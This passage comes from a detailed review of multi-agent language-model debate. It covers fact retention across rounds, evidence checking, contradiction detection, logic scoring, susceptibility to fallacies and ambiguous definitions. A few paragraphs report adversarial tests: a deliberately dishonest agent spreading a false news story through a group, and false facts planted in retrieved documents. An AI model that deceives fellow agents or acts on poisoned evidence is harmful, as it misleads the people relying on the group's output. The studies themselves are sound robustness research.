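| After correcting false facts | 18 | 2 | 90% | 100% |

Precision rises from 70% to 90% in both debates, but the second biography contains twice as many true facts as the first, so precision alone would be misleading. Retention alone would also be misleading, because agents that changed nothing would score 100%.

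Retention only covers facts that the agents stated at some point. To find facts they never mentioned, an experimenter must compare the text with an outside list. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) takes the relevant atomic facts from a set of background documents and measures what share of them the text includes. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also weights the facts by importance, so omitting the Suez Canal from de Lesseps's biography would lower the score more than omitting his birthplace. Any such list involves judgment, because nobody can say exactly which facts a good biography must contain.

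The best-known early evidence that debate improves factual writing comes from a test that was lenient about omissions. Du and colleagues collected facts about 524 well-known computer scientists from Wikipedia and asked an early ChatGPT model to write their biographies. A single agent scored 66.0%, a single agent revising its own work scored 68.3%, and three agents debating scored 73.8%. They did not run a majority vote, because free-text biographies have no common answer to count.

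To score each biography, ChatGPT judged whether it was consistent with each reference fact, answering yes, no or uncertain. Du and colleagues ignored every fact that received "uncertain". A biography that omits a fact neither confirms nor contradicts it, so the scores probably left out many omissions.

Suppose a biography matches five of ten reference facts, contradicts three and omits two. If the grader marks the omissions as uncertain, the score is 5/8, or 62.5%. Deleting two of the false statements raises it to 5/6, or 83%, without adding any true facts. If the agents also deleted one of the true statements, the score would still be 4/5, or 80%. Because the agents often omitted disputed facts, deletions may account for part of the 7.8-point gain over a single agent. Removing false statements is an improvement, but the result doesn't show how much correct information the agents recovered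 or lost. The test also missed invented details that the reference facts didn't cover, as Du and colleagues acknowledge.

### Facts that disappear during discussion

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured retention directly. Their test, DELIBTRACE, uses 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories, each with a yes-or-no question. In one dilemma, a woman plans to stop reminding her boyfriend to renew his passport, and she will go on holiday without him if he forgets. The agents discuss whether she is wrong.

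GPT-5 first splits each story into atomic facts, about 12 per dilemma and 16 per news story. It marks roughly half to two thirds of these facts as critical, meaning they could affect the answer. Each agent receives only some of the facts and a stance, yes or no. In round 0, each agent writes a post that must mention all its facts. In each of the three later rounds, it reads its own last post and other agents' posts, then writes an updated view in one paragraph. After every round, GPT-5 checks which of the original facts each post still expresses.

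Wan and colleagues compare the facts before and after with the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of different items in both sets together:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

For group retention, X contains all the facts handed out at the start, and Y contains the original facts that at least one agent mentions in the current round. Since Y contains only facts from X, the index equals the share of original facts that the agents still mention. The table gives this share for critical facts when all agents could read each other's posts.

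| Model and type of story | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, dilemmas | 100% | 79.0% | 60.1% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4.1, news | 100% | 65.9% | 43.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3, dilemmas | 100% | 92.9% | 84.7% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3, news | 99.9% | 84.9% | 72.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5, dilemmas | 100% | 95.2% | 85.2% | 78.3% |
| Qwen 3.5, news | 99.8% | 92.4% | 80.0% | 71.5% |

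GPT-4.1 agents lost the most, just over 72% of critical facts, when they discussed news stories and could read only a few neighbours' posts. The facts that survived were more general than those that disappeared. As the agents stated less of the evidence, their stances moved closer together.

The results for individual agents look worse, with losses of 61% to 85%, but they partly reflect how retention is calculated, a problem the group figures don't have. If an agent starts with five facts, keeps them all and picks up five more from other agents, its retention falls to 50% because only five of the ten facts are in both its starting and final sets.

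A group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts in the news stories, compared with 35.7% for a group of three GPT versions. Wan and colleagues conclude that diversity slows the loss, but most of this gap probably comes from including two models that drop fewer facts anyway. Groups made up only of Gemini or only of Qwen kept more facts than the mixed group, and the average for the three models on their own was about 56%.

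An agent that doesn't mention a fact may not have forgotten it. It may leave the fact out because nobody disputes it, or because it has only one paragraph and must respond to several other agents. GPT-4.1, which lost the most, also wrote the shortest summaries of news articles in a separate test (87 words on average, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini). Some omissions may also have been harmless, since human annotators agreed with GPT-5's labels of which facts were critical only about 77% of the time.

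The objection fails for the group figures because, from round 1 on, an agent sees the question, its own previous post and the posts it can read from other agents, but not its original list of facts. Once a fact is missing from every post, no agent has it in the next round. The prompts also include an instruction to keep known facts and the details of the event as far as possible.

Repeated rewriting explains only a small part of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents revised their posts about news stories without reading anyone else's, they lost 19.2% of the critical facts in three rounds, compared with 67.8% in full discussion. Some of this difference may arise because space is limited and agents in a discussion use part of it to respond to their opponents.

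It is less certain whether the missing facts led to worse decisions. GPT-5 judged that the facts remaining in round 3 would give a misleading picture of the story in 64.5% of the dilemmas and 58.4% of the news stories, but this is only one model's judgment of a list of facts. Wan and colleagues also tested clear-cut dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. After discussion, the group's majority was wrong in 19.2% of them. Lost facts could explain those errors, but so could pressure to agree or the stances that the agents had to adopt at the start.

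*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes a test that doesn't rely on counting how often facts are mentioned. Each agent knows some shared facts and one fact hidden from the others. The agents can solve the problem with all the facts, but not with the shared facts and only one hidden fact. A right answer therefore indicates that the group combined its information, even if the final posts don't repeat it. Experimenters still have to allow for lucky guesses.

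A debate designer can prevent this kind of loss by including the original facts in every prompt. An agent could then stop mentioning a fact and still return to it two rounds later.

### What a source document changes

When the prompt includes a source document, agents can check their claims against it as well as against one another's answers. If both agents call de Lesseps an engineer but the prompt includes an encyclopedia article describing him as a diplomat, the article contradicts their shared error. Koupaee and colleagues gave agents the same kind of check by having them compare summaries with their source documents. But agents can still misread a document in the same way, and they cannot find evidence that it doesn't contain.

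Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested a panel of three GPT-5.5 agents that read the same claim and evidence. One agent looked for flaws, one defended the claim and one checked whether the evidence covered it fully. Each judged the claim independently, then again after reading the others' arguments. Most second-round arguments were close in meaning to one from the first round. The defender and the coverage checker tended to fail on the same claims, with error correlations between 0.67 and 0.93.

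Ji compared the panel's verdicts with those of a single, smaller model, GPT-5 mini, and counted how many of the panel's verdicts were right where the two differed. RAGTruth contains answers that models wrote from retrieved documents, and the task is to spot unsupported content. WiCE pairs Wikipedia claims with evidence. Each claim in Composed joins four WiCE claims and counts as supported only if all four are.

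| Benchmark | Single model's accuracy | Changed verdicts that ended right | Expected if changes were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 63.8% | 54.3% | 36.2% |
| Composed | 48.5% | 50.2% | 51.5% |
| WiCE | 82.8% | 29.6% | 17.2% |

The last column follows from having only two verdicts, supported and not supported. Leaving aside abstentions, changing a wrong verdict always makes it right, so random changes would end right as often as the single model was wrong. Accuracy rises only if more than half of the changes end right. Fewer than half did on WiCE, so the changes lowered accuracy there, even though they ended right more often than random changes would.

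These percentages compare a single model with a panel made up of other models, so they don't measure correction rates between rounds of a debate. The comparison also depends heavily on which single model is used. On another benchmark, the panel beat GPT-5 mini by 8.5 points but trailed a reasoning model by 1.3.

The counts behind the percentages also don't match the number of panel verdicts. Ji ran 500 RAGTruth examples in six speaking orders, for 3,000 verdicts, but reports 3,792 changes. Ji may have counted changes in individual agents' verdicts. Either way, the changes cannot explain the difference in accuracy between the panel and the single model.

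Agents that search different sources can find evidence the others lack. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), one agent retrieves passages from a document collection and another searches the web. Both can rewrite their queries each round, so an objection from one can lead the other to search for a particular name or date. The researchers found that three rounds were enough on a fact-checking benchmark, and they suspect that longer debates encourage speculation and amplify errors.

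Retrieved documents can also contradict one another, and many systems hide these conflicts from the agents by passing on only the top-ranked version. In *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) instead passed on the conflicting facts with their ranking. This raised F1 by 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1 at the same cost. When they planted false facts in 122 items, passing on the conflicts reduced the number of successful attacks from 22 to 7. Apparently the agents could often choose correctly between conflicting facts if the retrieval step passed them on.

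In DELIBTRACE, Wan and colleagues tested groups of agents that had no documents to consult and included one dishonest participant. They gave that participant a false version of a news story, while the others together held the facts needed to refute it. The false content appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs, even though GPT-4.1 had identified every one of these stories as false when it had the full article.

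A verdict can be wrong even when the quotations behind it are verified. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), two agents quoted passages for and against a claim. A program confirmed that each quotation appeared in the source, and a third agent judged what it proved without knowing which side had offered it. Of the verdicts that passed these checks, 77% to 81% were correct. A program can confirm that a sentence is in a document, but deciding whether the sentence supports the claim requires interpretation.

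Models also don't rely only on the documents they receive. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims, their procedures still produced a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Those verdicts had no basis in the supplied passages, though some may have been right because models can reproduce facts from their training.

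## Logical inconsistencies: checking whether the steps fit together

Agents can find a logical error by comparing statements they already have, but they need evidence to settle a factual question such as when the Suez Canal opened. Three kinds of logical error occur in debates.

| Fault | Example | What the fault shows |
|---|---|---|
| An agent contradicts itself | It dates the canal's opening to 1869 but adds that ships had paid tolls there since 1866 | At least one of its own claims is false |
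| Two agents hold incompatible claims | One dates the opening to 1869, the other to 1859 | At least one agent is wrong, and both may be |
| A conclusion does not follow | "The canal shortened Britain's route to India, so Britain paid for its construction" | The reason does not support the conclusion, which may still be true |

An answer can be right even if it does not follow from the argument given for it. An agent that changes its answer because another agent has refuted its argument may therefore give up a correct answer.

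A conclusion follows from its premises if no possible situation would make the premises true and the conclusion false. So a conclusion C follows from the premises P1, …, Pn exactly when the set {P1, …, Pn, not C} is inconsistent, meaning that its statements can't all be true. Checking sets of statements for inconsistency therefore covers all three faults. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the premises are false. For example, "Every capital is a port, and Madrid is a capital, so Madrid is a port" is valid, although its first premise is false.

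### A strict test for contradiction

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, count a contradiction only if an answer makes incompatible claims about the same object, value or conclusion, under the same conditions, and leaves the conflict unresolved. For a debate, this definition translates into four questions:

1. Are both claims about the same thing? De Lesseps's canal company prospered, and de Lesseps's canal company collapsed. Both claims are true, because the first is about Suez and the second about Panama.
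2. Do both claims apply under the same conditions? The Suez Canal was about 164 km long in 1869 and is about 193 km long today.
3. Does the agent still assert both? An agent that answers 1859 in round 0 and 1869 in round 1 has made a correction. An agent that assumes something only to test it has not asserted it.
4. Is it impossible for both to be true? De Lesseps was born in France and also in Versailles.

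Two claims contradict each other only if the answer to all four questions is yes.

Rules can conflict without producing a contradiction if one of them has priority. *AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning*, a small course project from 2025, uses puzzles with such rules. In one, rule 1 implies that a mermaid keeps a secret, while rule 4, which has priority, can imply that she reveals it. An agent may cite both rules as long as it follows rule 4 when they conflict. But rule 4 applies only if the mermaid has negotiated a deal with a woodpecker, and the printed facts don't mention one. The published answer, that she reveals the secret, therefore doesn't follow from the puzzle as printed.

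Language models often misjudge contradictions. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared five models' labels with human labels on 2,500 answers to questions about images. Hy3, a model from Tencent, had an F1 of 82.4 for needless repetition but only 57.4 for contradictions. Humans had marked fewer than half of the contradictions Hy3 reported, and Hy3 missed 30% of the ones humans had marked. Hy3 saw only the text, which made its task harder, but the models that saw the images also did worse on contradictions than on repetition.

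### A wrong answer that passes three of four checks

Comparing claims two at a time can miss an inconsistency that involves a whole set of them. A four-player puzzle from *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* shows how. Each player is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. There is exactly one spy. The players make these statements:

- Rachel says that her role is the same as Violet's.
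- Violet says that Rachel's statement is true.
- Olivia says that one of those two statements is true and the other false.
- Peter says that exactly one of two claims is true. Claim 1 is that the four players include an even number of knaves. Claim 2 is that an odd number of the other three players are lying.

Suppose an agent proposes that Rachel is a knave and Violet is the spy. The first three statements fit:

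1. Rachel's statement is false because the two roles differ, and a knave must lie.
2. Violet's statement is false because Rachel is lying, and a spy may lie.
3. Olivia's statement is false because neither of the other two is telling the truth. Violet is the only spy, so Olivia must be a knave.

Peter must then be a knight or a knave. Rachel, Violet and Olivia are all lying, and three is odd, so claim 2 is true. If Peter is a knight, there are two knaves, so claim 1 is also true. His statement that exactly one claim is true would then be false, but a knight cannot lie. If Peter is a knave, there are three knaves, so claim 1 is false. His statement would then be true, but a knave cannot tell the truth. Peter can be neither, so the proposal must be wrong. Swapping Rachel's and Violet's roles fails in the same way because it leaves all the counts the same.

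An objection such as "I disagree, Rachel is a knight" gives the other agent no reasoning to check. A more useful objection would be: "If Rachel is a knave and Violet is the spy, Olivia must be a knave. Peter's statement would then be false if he is a knight and true if he is a knave, so Rachel and Violet cannot have those roles." This objection starts from the other agent's own assumption and shows that it leads to a contradiction. The other agent can verify each step without knowing the solution.

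The objection doesn't supply the solution, though. Violet's statement is true exactly when Rachel's is, so they are either both lying or both telling the truth. If they are lying, their roles differ, which makes one a knave and the other the spy, and both arrangements have already been ruled out. So they must be telling the truth, which means they have the same role, and since there is only one spy, both are knights. Olivia is lying, so either she or Peter is the spy. If she is the spy, Peter again has no possible role, because he would be lying as a knight and telling the truth as a knave. Olivia is therefore a knave and Peter is the spy, which is the only solution.

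### How agents debated the puzzles

The researchers built 1,800 puzzles, 300 for each size from four to nine players, and tested each debate setup on 100 of them. Each agent first assigned a role to every player. The agents then discussed one player at a time, and every agent wrote a new complete solution after each discussion. At the end, a majority vote settled each player's role separately, and a supervisor model broke ties.

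Two features of this procedure work against logical consistency. During each discussion, the prompt told agents not to consider other players' roles. Taken literally, this rules out the objection about Peter, which depends on everyone's roles, although agents could still make the connection when they revised their complete solutions. Voting on each player separately can also produce a solution that breaks a rule every agent followed, as in this constructed example:

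| | Rachel | Violet | Olivia | Peter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (right) | Knight | Knight | Knave | Spy |
| Agent 2 | Knight | Knight | Spy | Knave |
| Agent 3 | Knave | Spy | Knave | Knave |
| Majority | Knight | Knight | Knave | Knave |

Each agent names exactly one spy, but the majority solution has none.

Accuracy nevertheless rose sharply. The figures below are the shares of puzzles with every role right.

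| Players | Vote, before and after debate | Average agent, before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% to 69.3% | 35.3% to 77.1% |
| 6 | 6.0% to 46.7% | 27.1% to 55.6% |
| 8 | 3.3% to 36.0% | 22.7% to 44.9% |

The vote before debate is a poor baseline because it was less accurate than the average agent. Most teams mixed strong and weak models, so two weak agents could outvote a strong one. The average agent's accuracy still roughly doubled, and the supervisor can't have caused that gain because it affected only the vote. But each agent wrote a new solution after every discussion, and some of the improvement may have come from these extra attempts. The researchers did not test how much agents improve by revising alone.

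The researchers varied six factors:

| Factor | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Team size | A fourth agent joined | Higher accuracy |
| Team composition | Strong, weak or mixed models | Strong teams did best, and variety among strong models helped modestly |
| Visible confidence | Agents saw one another's confidence ratings | No significant effect |
| Order | Agents chose the order of discussion | No significant effect |
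| Depth | Two passes through the players instead of one | No significant effect |
| Difficulty | More players | Lower accuracy |

The team-size result doesn't show that larger groups are better, because the fourth agent was always the strongest model available. Other things being equal, teams that began without a clear majority ended with more correct roles.

Agents running on stronger models more often left a wrong majority for the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini did so in roughly a third of cases, while in one team the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite hardly ever did. These rates don't measure how often a correct minority persuaded the others, because some wrong majorities were presumably unanimous and some agents may have switched after rechecking their own reasoning. Agents in a minority were more likely to keep a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

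The researchers also had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the agents' reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. Agents that followed highly rated reasons ended with the right answer more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 55% for most agents that did not. This comparison exaggerates the effect of good reasoning, because DeepSeek-R1 had the solution and rated a disagreement highly only if it identified a real error, so highly rated reasons tended to point towards the right answer.

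### Tests with newer reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, change their answers much less often than other models. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode changed 2.2% to 6.1% of its answers during debate, while models of similar size without extended reasoning changed 42% to 90%. Changing answers less often limits how many correct answers are lost, but also how many wrong ones are fixed. In two small tests, the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly fell during debate, from 75% to 73% and from 93% to 91%. It did not fall in either test when the agents revised alone.

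Debate can help when a model applies a rule but misses an exception. *L-MAD* (2026) describes a legal question about someone with restricted legal capacity who acts as another person's agent. Such an act normally cannot be cancelled on grounds of capacity, but the law makes an exception when the other person's capacity is also restricted. A model working alone overlooked the exception. In the debate, one debater pointed it out and the other two agreed. But agreement was only a moderate sign of correctness. For mid-tier models, unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time and split votes 48%.

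Some recent systems avoid direct argument. *Multi-Agent Debate and Visual Information Extraction for SeePhys Pro* (2026) describes a competition-winning system for physics problems that combines GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents see earlier solutions that have passed a check, but they never send one another rebuttals. This limits the spread of bad reasoning but also prevents agents from raising objections like the one about Peter.

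### When both sides expect to win

Two agents can also hold incompatible beliefs about the debate itself. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on policy questions among ten models in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. After each of its three speeches, an agent privately estimated its chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 72.9% after the first speech to 83.3% after the last. Only one side can win, so the true chances cannot add up to more than 100%, but in 61.7% of the debates both agents put their own chance at 75% or higher after the last speech.

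Neither agent necessarily contradicts itself, because the two estimates conflict only with each other. Each agent had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's, but this slight difference in information cannot explain the average estimate. Half of all sides lose, so well-judged estimates would average 50% whatever the agents knew. Judge models favoured the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time, which could justify high estimates on that side only if the other side's estimates were correspondingly low.

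Confidence also rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%, when models debated copies of themselves and knew that their opponents were equally capable. When Prasad and Nguyen told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence started at 50% but still rose to 57.1%. Prompting the models to consider how their opponent could win reduced the increase to about three percentage points. Rising confidence during a debate is therefore poor evidence that a model's argument has survived criticism.

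### Scoring an argument's logic

Puzzles have known solutions, but most arguments don't. To score open-ended debates, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InspireDebate*, use two measures, each calculated over all rounds:

- Logical validity = conclusions that follow from the stated premises / all conclusions
- Fact authenticity = factual claims judged true / all factual claims

An argument needs both valid reasoning and true premises, because valid reasoning from false premises can lead to a false conclusion. To check fact authenticity, a model splits the text into separate claims, searches the web and judges each one. If the search finds nothing, the model is prompted to rely on what it already knows.

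To check logical validity, a language model first translates the argument into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "every", "some", "and", "not" and "if … then". It then applies rules of inference and labels each conclusion true, false or unknown. No theorem prover (a program that checks formal deductions) verifies the result.

The published example shows how this can go wrong. The argument is that schools should ban junk food because it causes health problems and schools are responsible for pupils' well-being. The translation adds the premise that anything that causes health problems should be banned. The ban follows from this premise, but the speaker never stated the premise, and few people would accept it, since it would also ban peanuts and many medicines. The model also accepts the conclusion that schools' responsibility for health implies a ban. It cites the premise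 that schools have this responsibility, but that premise doesn't connect the responsibility to a ban.

The logic score correlated with human judgments at 0.341, and the fact score at 0.230. Combining both with four scores for presentation, such as clarity and emotional appeal, gave a correlation of 0.643. Wang, Li and colleagues also trained four models to raise the combined score. For the smallest, Qwen-1.5B, the automatic logic score rose by 0.33, while human ratings of its logic rose by only 0.16. The two gains were much closer for the other three models.

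### Where translation into logic fails

A theorem prover would remove errors in the inference step, but it can check only the formulas it is given. The knight-and-knave puzzles without spies suit this method. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) turns each role into a true-or-false variable and each statement into a constraint, so a solver can check them directly. Ordinary arguments are harder to translate into formulas.

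*Quizzing the Translation* (Suo and Emami, 2026) gives the example "Holding companies hold several companies". A translation into logic that replaces "some company" with "every company" turns this into the claim that every holding company holds every company. The two formulas look almost identical, so measures of textual similarity give the wrong one a high score. Even the expert translation is inexact, because it requires only one company where the sentence has "several".

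They instead test what a translation implies. A program takes a correct formula and derives statements that the translation must imply and stronger statements that it must not, and a prover checks each one. An audit of 434 translations by two older models found only 29 errors. But the method needs a correct formula, which a live debate doesn't provide, and 16 of the 150 expert formulas in the audit were wrong. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports that correcting the reference formulas in two standard datasets raised models' measured accuracy by 11 to 23 percentage points, so earlier tests had underrated the models.

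Another obstacle is that a prover treats each name as a separate concept. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the example of "like" and "likes", which a solver does not recognise as the same relation. If opposing agents use different names for the same property or relation, the prover will miss a contradiction between their arguments. When Suo and Emami let the models choose their own names, 71% to 78% of the translations used different names from the expert version, although such translations can still be correct.

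*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) argues that a translation into first-order logic is correct only relative to a chosen vocabulary and a set of background assumptions. For example, a prover cannot derive a contradiction from "the canal opened in 1859" and "the canal opened in 1869" unless it has the premise that a canal opens only once.

The most serious problem for debates is that translators sometimes repair faulty reasoning. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs, step by step, into the proof-checking language Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). Most of the unfaithful corrections, 12 cases, involved small slips by the student, such as leaving out an operation on a matrix. The translator made these corrections even though it was instructed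 to preserve the student's meaning when it was wrong. In a debate, such a translator would raise the logic scores of faulty arguments by hiding their faults.

Translating the formula back into ordinary language is not a reliable check, because the second translation can hide an error made in the first (*FormalRx*, 2026). A formula can also pass a computer's checks and still be useless. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) found statements that were true by definition and others whose assumptions could never hold. An agent whose premises contradict each other could get a perfect validity score, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. A scorer should therefore test the premises for consistency before testing the conclusion.

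### When bad arguments persuade

Agents may also accept an argument whose conclusion does not follow. In *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?*, Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues ran an early test of this in mid-2023 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A persuader argued for 200 claims on controversial topics, either with ordinary reasoning or with help from a model that inserted fallacies. GPT-3.5 came to agree in 29% of debates with ordinary reasoning and in 37% with fallacies. For GPT-4, the rates were 37% and 67%. However, the topics had no right answer, so a change of opinion was not necessarily an error. The list of fallacies also included false information, which is a factual fault rather than a logical one.

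Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, addressed the first weakness with 1,952 questions that each have one right answer. They tested a model on a question only if it answered correctly and then did not accept a wrong answer that they asserted without argument. They then gave the model up to three fallacious arguments for that answer. The table shows how often models released in 2023 and 2024 did not switch to the wrong answer, averaged over four sets of questions.

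| Model | Equivocation | Straw man | Appeal to authority | Circular reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29% | 57% | 80% | 93% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 78% | 67% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 85% | 80% | 93% |

A straw man misrepresents the opposing view before attacking it, and a circular argument assumes its own conclusion. On one set of questions, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it 7 to 13 points more resistant to most fallacies but slightly less resistant to appeals to authority. The arguments could use invented facts as well as faulty logic, so some models may have accepted a false premise and then reasoned correctly from it.

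Llama was weakest against equivocation, in which a word changes its meaning partway through an argument. For example, "Construction of the canal opened in 1859, so the canal opened in 1859" uses "opened" in two senses. A translator that uses the same symbol for both could cause a prover to classify this argument as valid.

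## Ambiguous definitions: when agents disagree about words

Two agents who accept the same facts may still give opposite answers if each uses a word consistently but in a different sense. Equivocation, by contrast, misleads because one speaker uses a word in two senses.

Suppose a town library has 1,000 members. Last year, 620 of them visited at least once and 410 borrowed a book. Two agents read these figures and must say whether most members are active. Agent A says yes, because 620 members visited. Agent B says no, because only 410 borrowed a book. Neither agent has reasoned badly, but they define "active" differently, so more evidence about the library won't settle their disagreement.

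### Fixing each reading in turn

A simple test can show whether a disagreement is about words:

1. Ask each agent which reading of the disputed term it used.
2. Write one version of the question for each reading, with the definition in place of the term.
3. Put every version to both agents in new conversations that don't include the debate.
4. Compare the answers within each version and between versions.

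For the library, the versions are "Did most members visit at least once last year?" and "Did most members borrow a book last year?" Both agents should answer yes to the first and no to the second. They agree on each version, but the answer changes with the reading, so the original question contained an ambiguous definition. In symbols, let a(i, k) be agent i's answer under reading k. The test points to an ambiguous definition if a(A, k) = a(B, k) for every reading k, but a(A, 1) ≠ a(A, 2).

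| Answers once the reading is fixed | Likely source of the disagreement |
|---|---|
| The agents agree on each version, and the answer differs between versions | An ambiguous definition |
| The agents disagree on at least one version | A fact or a step of reasoning, perhaps alongside an ambiguity |
| The agents give the same answer to every version | Something else, such as a slip or random variation |

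If B had misread 620 as 420, for example, the agents would still disagree about visits. If 700 members had borrowed a book, the answer to both versions would be yes, so the two senses of "active" could not explain why B said no.

The test uses new conversations because an agent that can see the debate may adopt the other's answer. Because answers are sampled randomly, the agents might also have agreed if asked the original question again. An experimenter should therefore repeat the original question as often as the rewritten ones and check whether specifying the intended reading produces more agreement than repetition does.

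The test starts from a disagreement, so it misses any ambiguity that the agents resolve the same way. If the librarian meant borrowers but both agents count visitors, both answer yes and nothing prompts them to check what "active" means.

### Ambiguous summaries

Koupaee and colleagues used debate to find ambiguous sentences in summaries. Their system, MADISSE, starts with two agents arguing that a summary is faithful and two arguing that it isn't. In each round, every agent reads the document, the summary, a list of guidelines and the earlier arguments, then gives a verdict with an explanation. The debate stops when all four agree. If they still disagree after three rounds, several adjudicator models each read the final arguments in a different order, then decide by majority vote.

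Assigning positions made the agents stricter. On meeting summaries, balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful summaries) was 68.2% for a single Llama 3 70B model, 69.1% for debate without assigned positions, 75.1% for debate with them, and 78.1% for a vote across three separate debates. With assigned positions, a single debate missed about 27% of unfaithful summaries, down from 58%, but wrongly rejected 25% of faithful ones, up from 4%. Koupaee and colleagues suspect that ambiguity caused some of these wrong rejections.

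The sentence about Merkel, Trump and Brexit counts as ambiguous because it is faithful on one plausible reading and unfaithful on the other. Koupaee and colleagues list 16 types of ambiguity in three main groups, with one type left over for other cases.

| Group | What the source contains | What the summary claims | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | A street festival will take place on 2 and 3 February | Some streets will be closed on those days | Whether a reasonable inference counts as faithful |
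| Meaning | Restaurants must show calorie counts on their menus | Restaurants must "post" calorie counts | Whether "post" means on the premises or online |
| Context | An expert describes a hypothetical cyberattack | An expert warned of long power cuts from cyberattacks | Whether the warning concerns a real threat |

In the festival example, the unclear word is "faithful", which the agents are supposed to apply to the summary but which does not appear in it. One of the guidelines allows support that is only implicit in the document, while another requires every word or phrase of the summary, or a paraphrase of it, to appear there. Two agents that rely on different guidelines can reach opposite verdicts on the same sentence, and settling what "faithful" means would end their dispute.

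Professional linguists checked 770 summary sentences, and 131 (17%) counted as ambiguous after a review by two experts. The published counts for the types of ambiguity add up to 155, although each sentence was supposed to be given only the one type that fit best. Only 16 of the 155 involve a word with two meanings or a sentence with two possible structures, the types closest to an ambiguous definition. The annotators' instructions also covered anything that makes a sentence hard to check, not just sentences with two readings that lead to opposite verdicts.

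People found the task difficult too. Before the expert review, agreement between annotators was about 0.40, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to about 0.73 after the review, but the experts had seen both annotators' answers.

Koupaee and colleagues compared four automatic ways of finding the ambiguous sentences. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
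|---|---|
| One model judges faithfulness 41 times, and a fairly even split counts as ambiguous | 52.0% |
| One model looks for the listed types of ambiguity | 59.3% |
| A sentence counts as ambiguous if no agent gives up its assigned position in three rounds | 66.1% |
| A model reads the debate's arguments and looks for the listed types | 71.4% |

The arguments helped because a model could check whether both sides had a sound case, but the best method's 71.4% accuracy is too low to filter sentences reliably. If it were equally accurate on both kinds of sentence, it would find about 94 of the 131 ambiguous ones but also flag about 183 of the other 639. About two out of three flags would then be wrong. The printed prompt for this method ends by asking for a verdict on faithfulness instead of ambiguity, which may be a copying mistake.

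When Koupaee and colleagues removed the sentences that people had marked as ambiguous, every method agreed better with human judgments of faithfulness, and debate improved slightly more than the others. Because people did the marking, this result shows what a perfect filter might achieve rather than how well the automatic one works. Removing sentences that are hard to check would probably raise the scores even if none of them were ambiguous.

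### When the agents must choose one answer

MADISSE's debaters can answer only "consistent" or "inconsistent". If the library question similarly allowed only yes or no, the ambiguity would look like an error. If the answer key is yes, B's no counts as wrong. The table of changes would then list a switch by B to yes as a correction and a switch by A to no as a corruption, though neither agent would have learned anything about the library. On ambiguous questions, the correction rate partly measures how often agents guess the reading that the question's author intended.

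This also limits the accuracy any agent can reach. Suppose 17% of questions are ambiguous, as in the annotated summaries, and the answer key accepts only one of two readings for each. An agent that makes no mistakes but picks a reading at random would contradict the key on half of these questions and score 91.5%.

Forcing agents to choose one answer can also produce a false consensus. B may accept "yes" because members who visit are active "in a sense", and the final record then shows both agents agreeing on a question that has two defensible answers.

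In *Completing Missing Annotation*, a study of search results, Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debate whether a passage supports a known answer to a question. One copy starts from the position that the passage is relevant, and the other that it is irrelevant. If they agree within two rounds, the program keeps their verdict; otherwise people decide. On 700 cases labelled by experts, their agreed verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 95.2%, compared with 73.9% for a single model, and only 3.5% of cases remained unresolved and went to people.

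Ban and colleagues then continued the debates to round 5 in 651 cases where the agents had agreed in round 1. The share of agreements that were wrong fell from 5.0% to 3.9% in round 2, then rose to 5.0% in round 3 and 5.1% by round 5. They conclude that debating for more than two rounds pushes cases that are still ambiguous towards a wrong verdict of "irrelevant".

This conclusion rests on small differences. The rise from 3.9% to 5.1% is about seven cases. In another test, a language model settled the cases that the agents could not. Allowing three rounds instead of two reduced the share of relevant passages correctly identified from 96.7% to 95.7%, or about two out of 212. The share of irrelevant passages correctly identified rose from 90.0% to 90.8%, or about four out of 488, so the total number of correct verdicts rose slightly.

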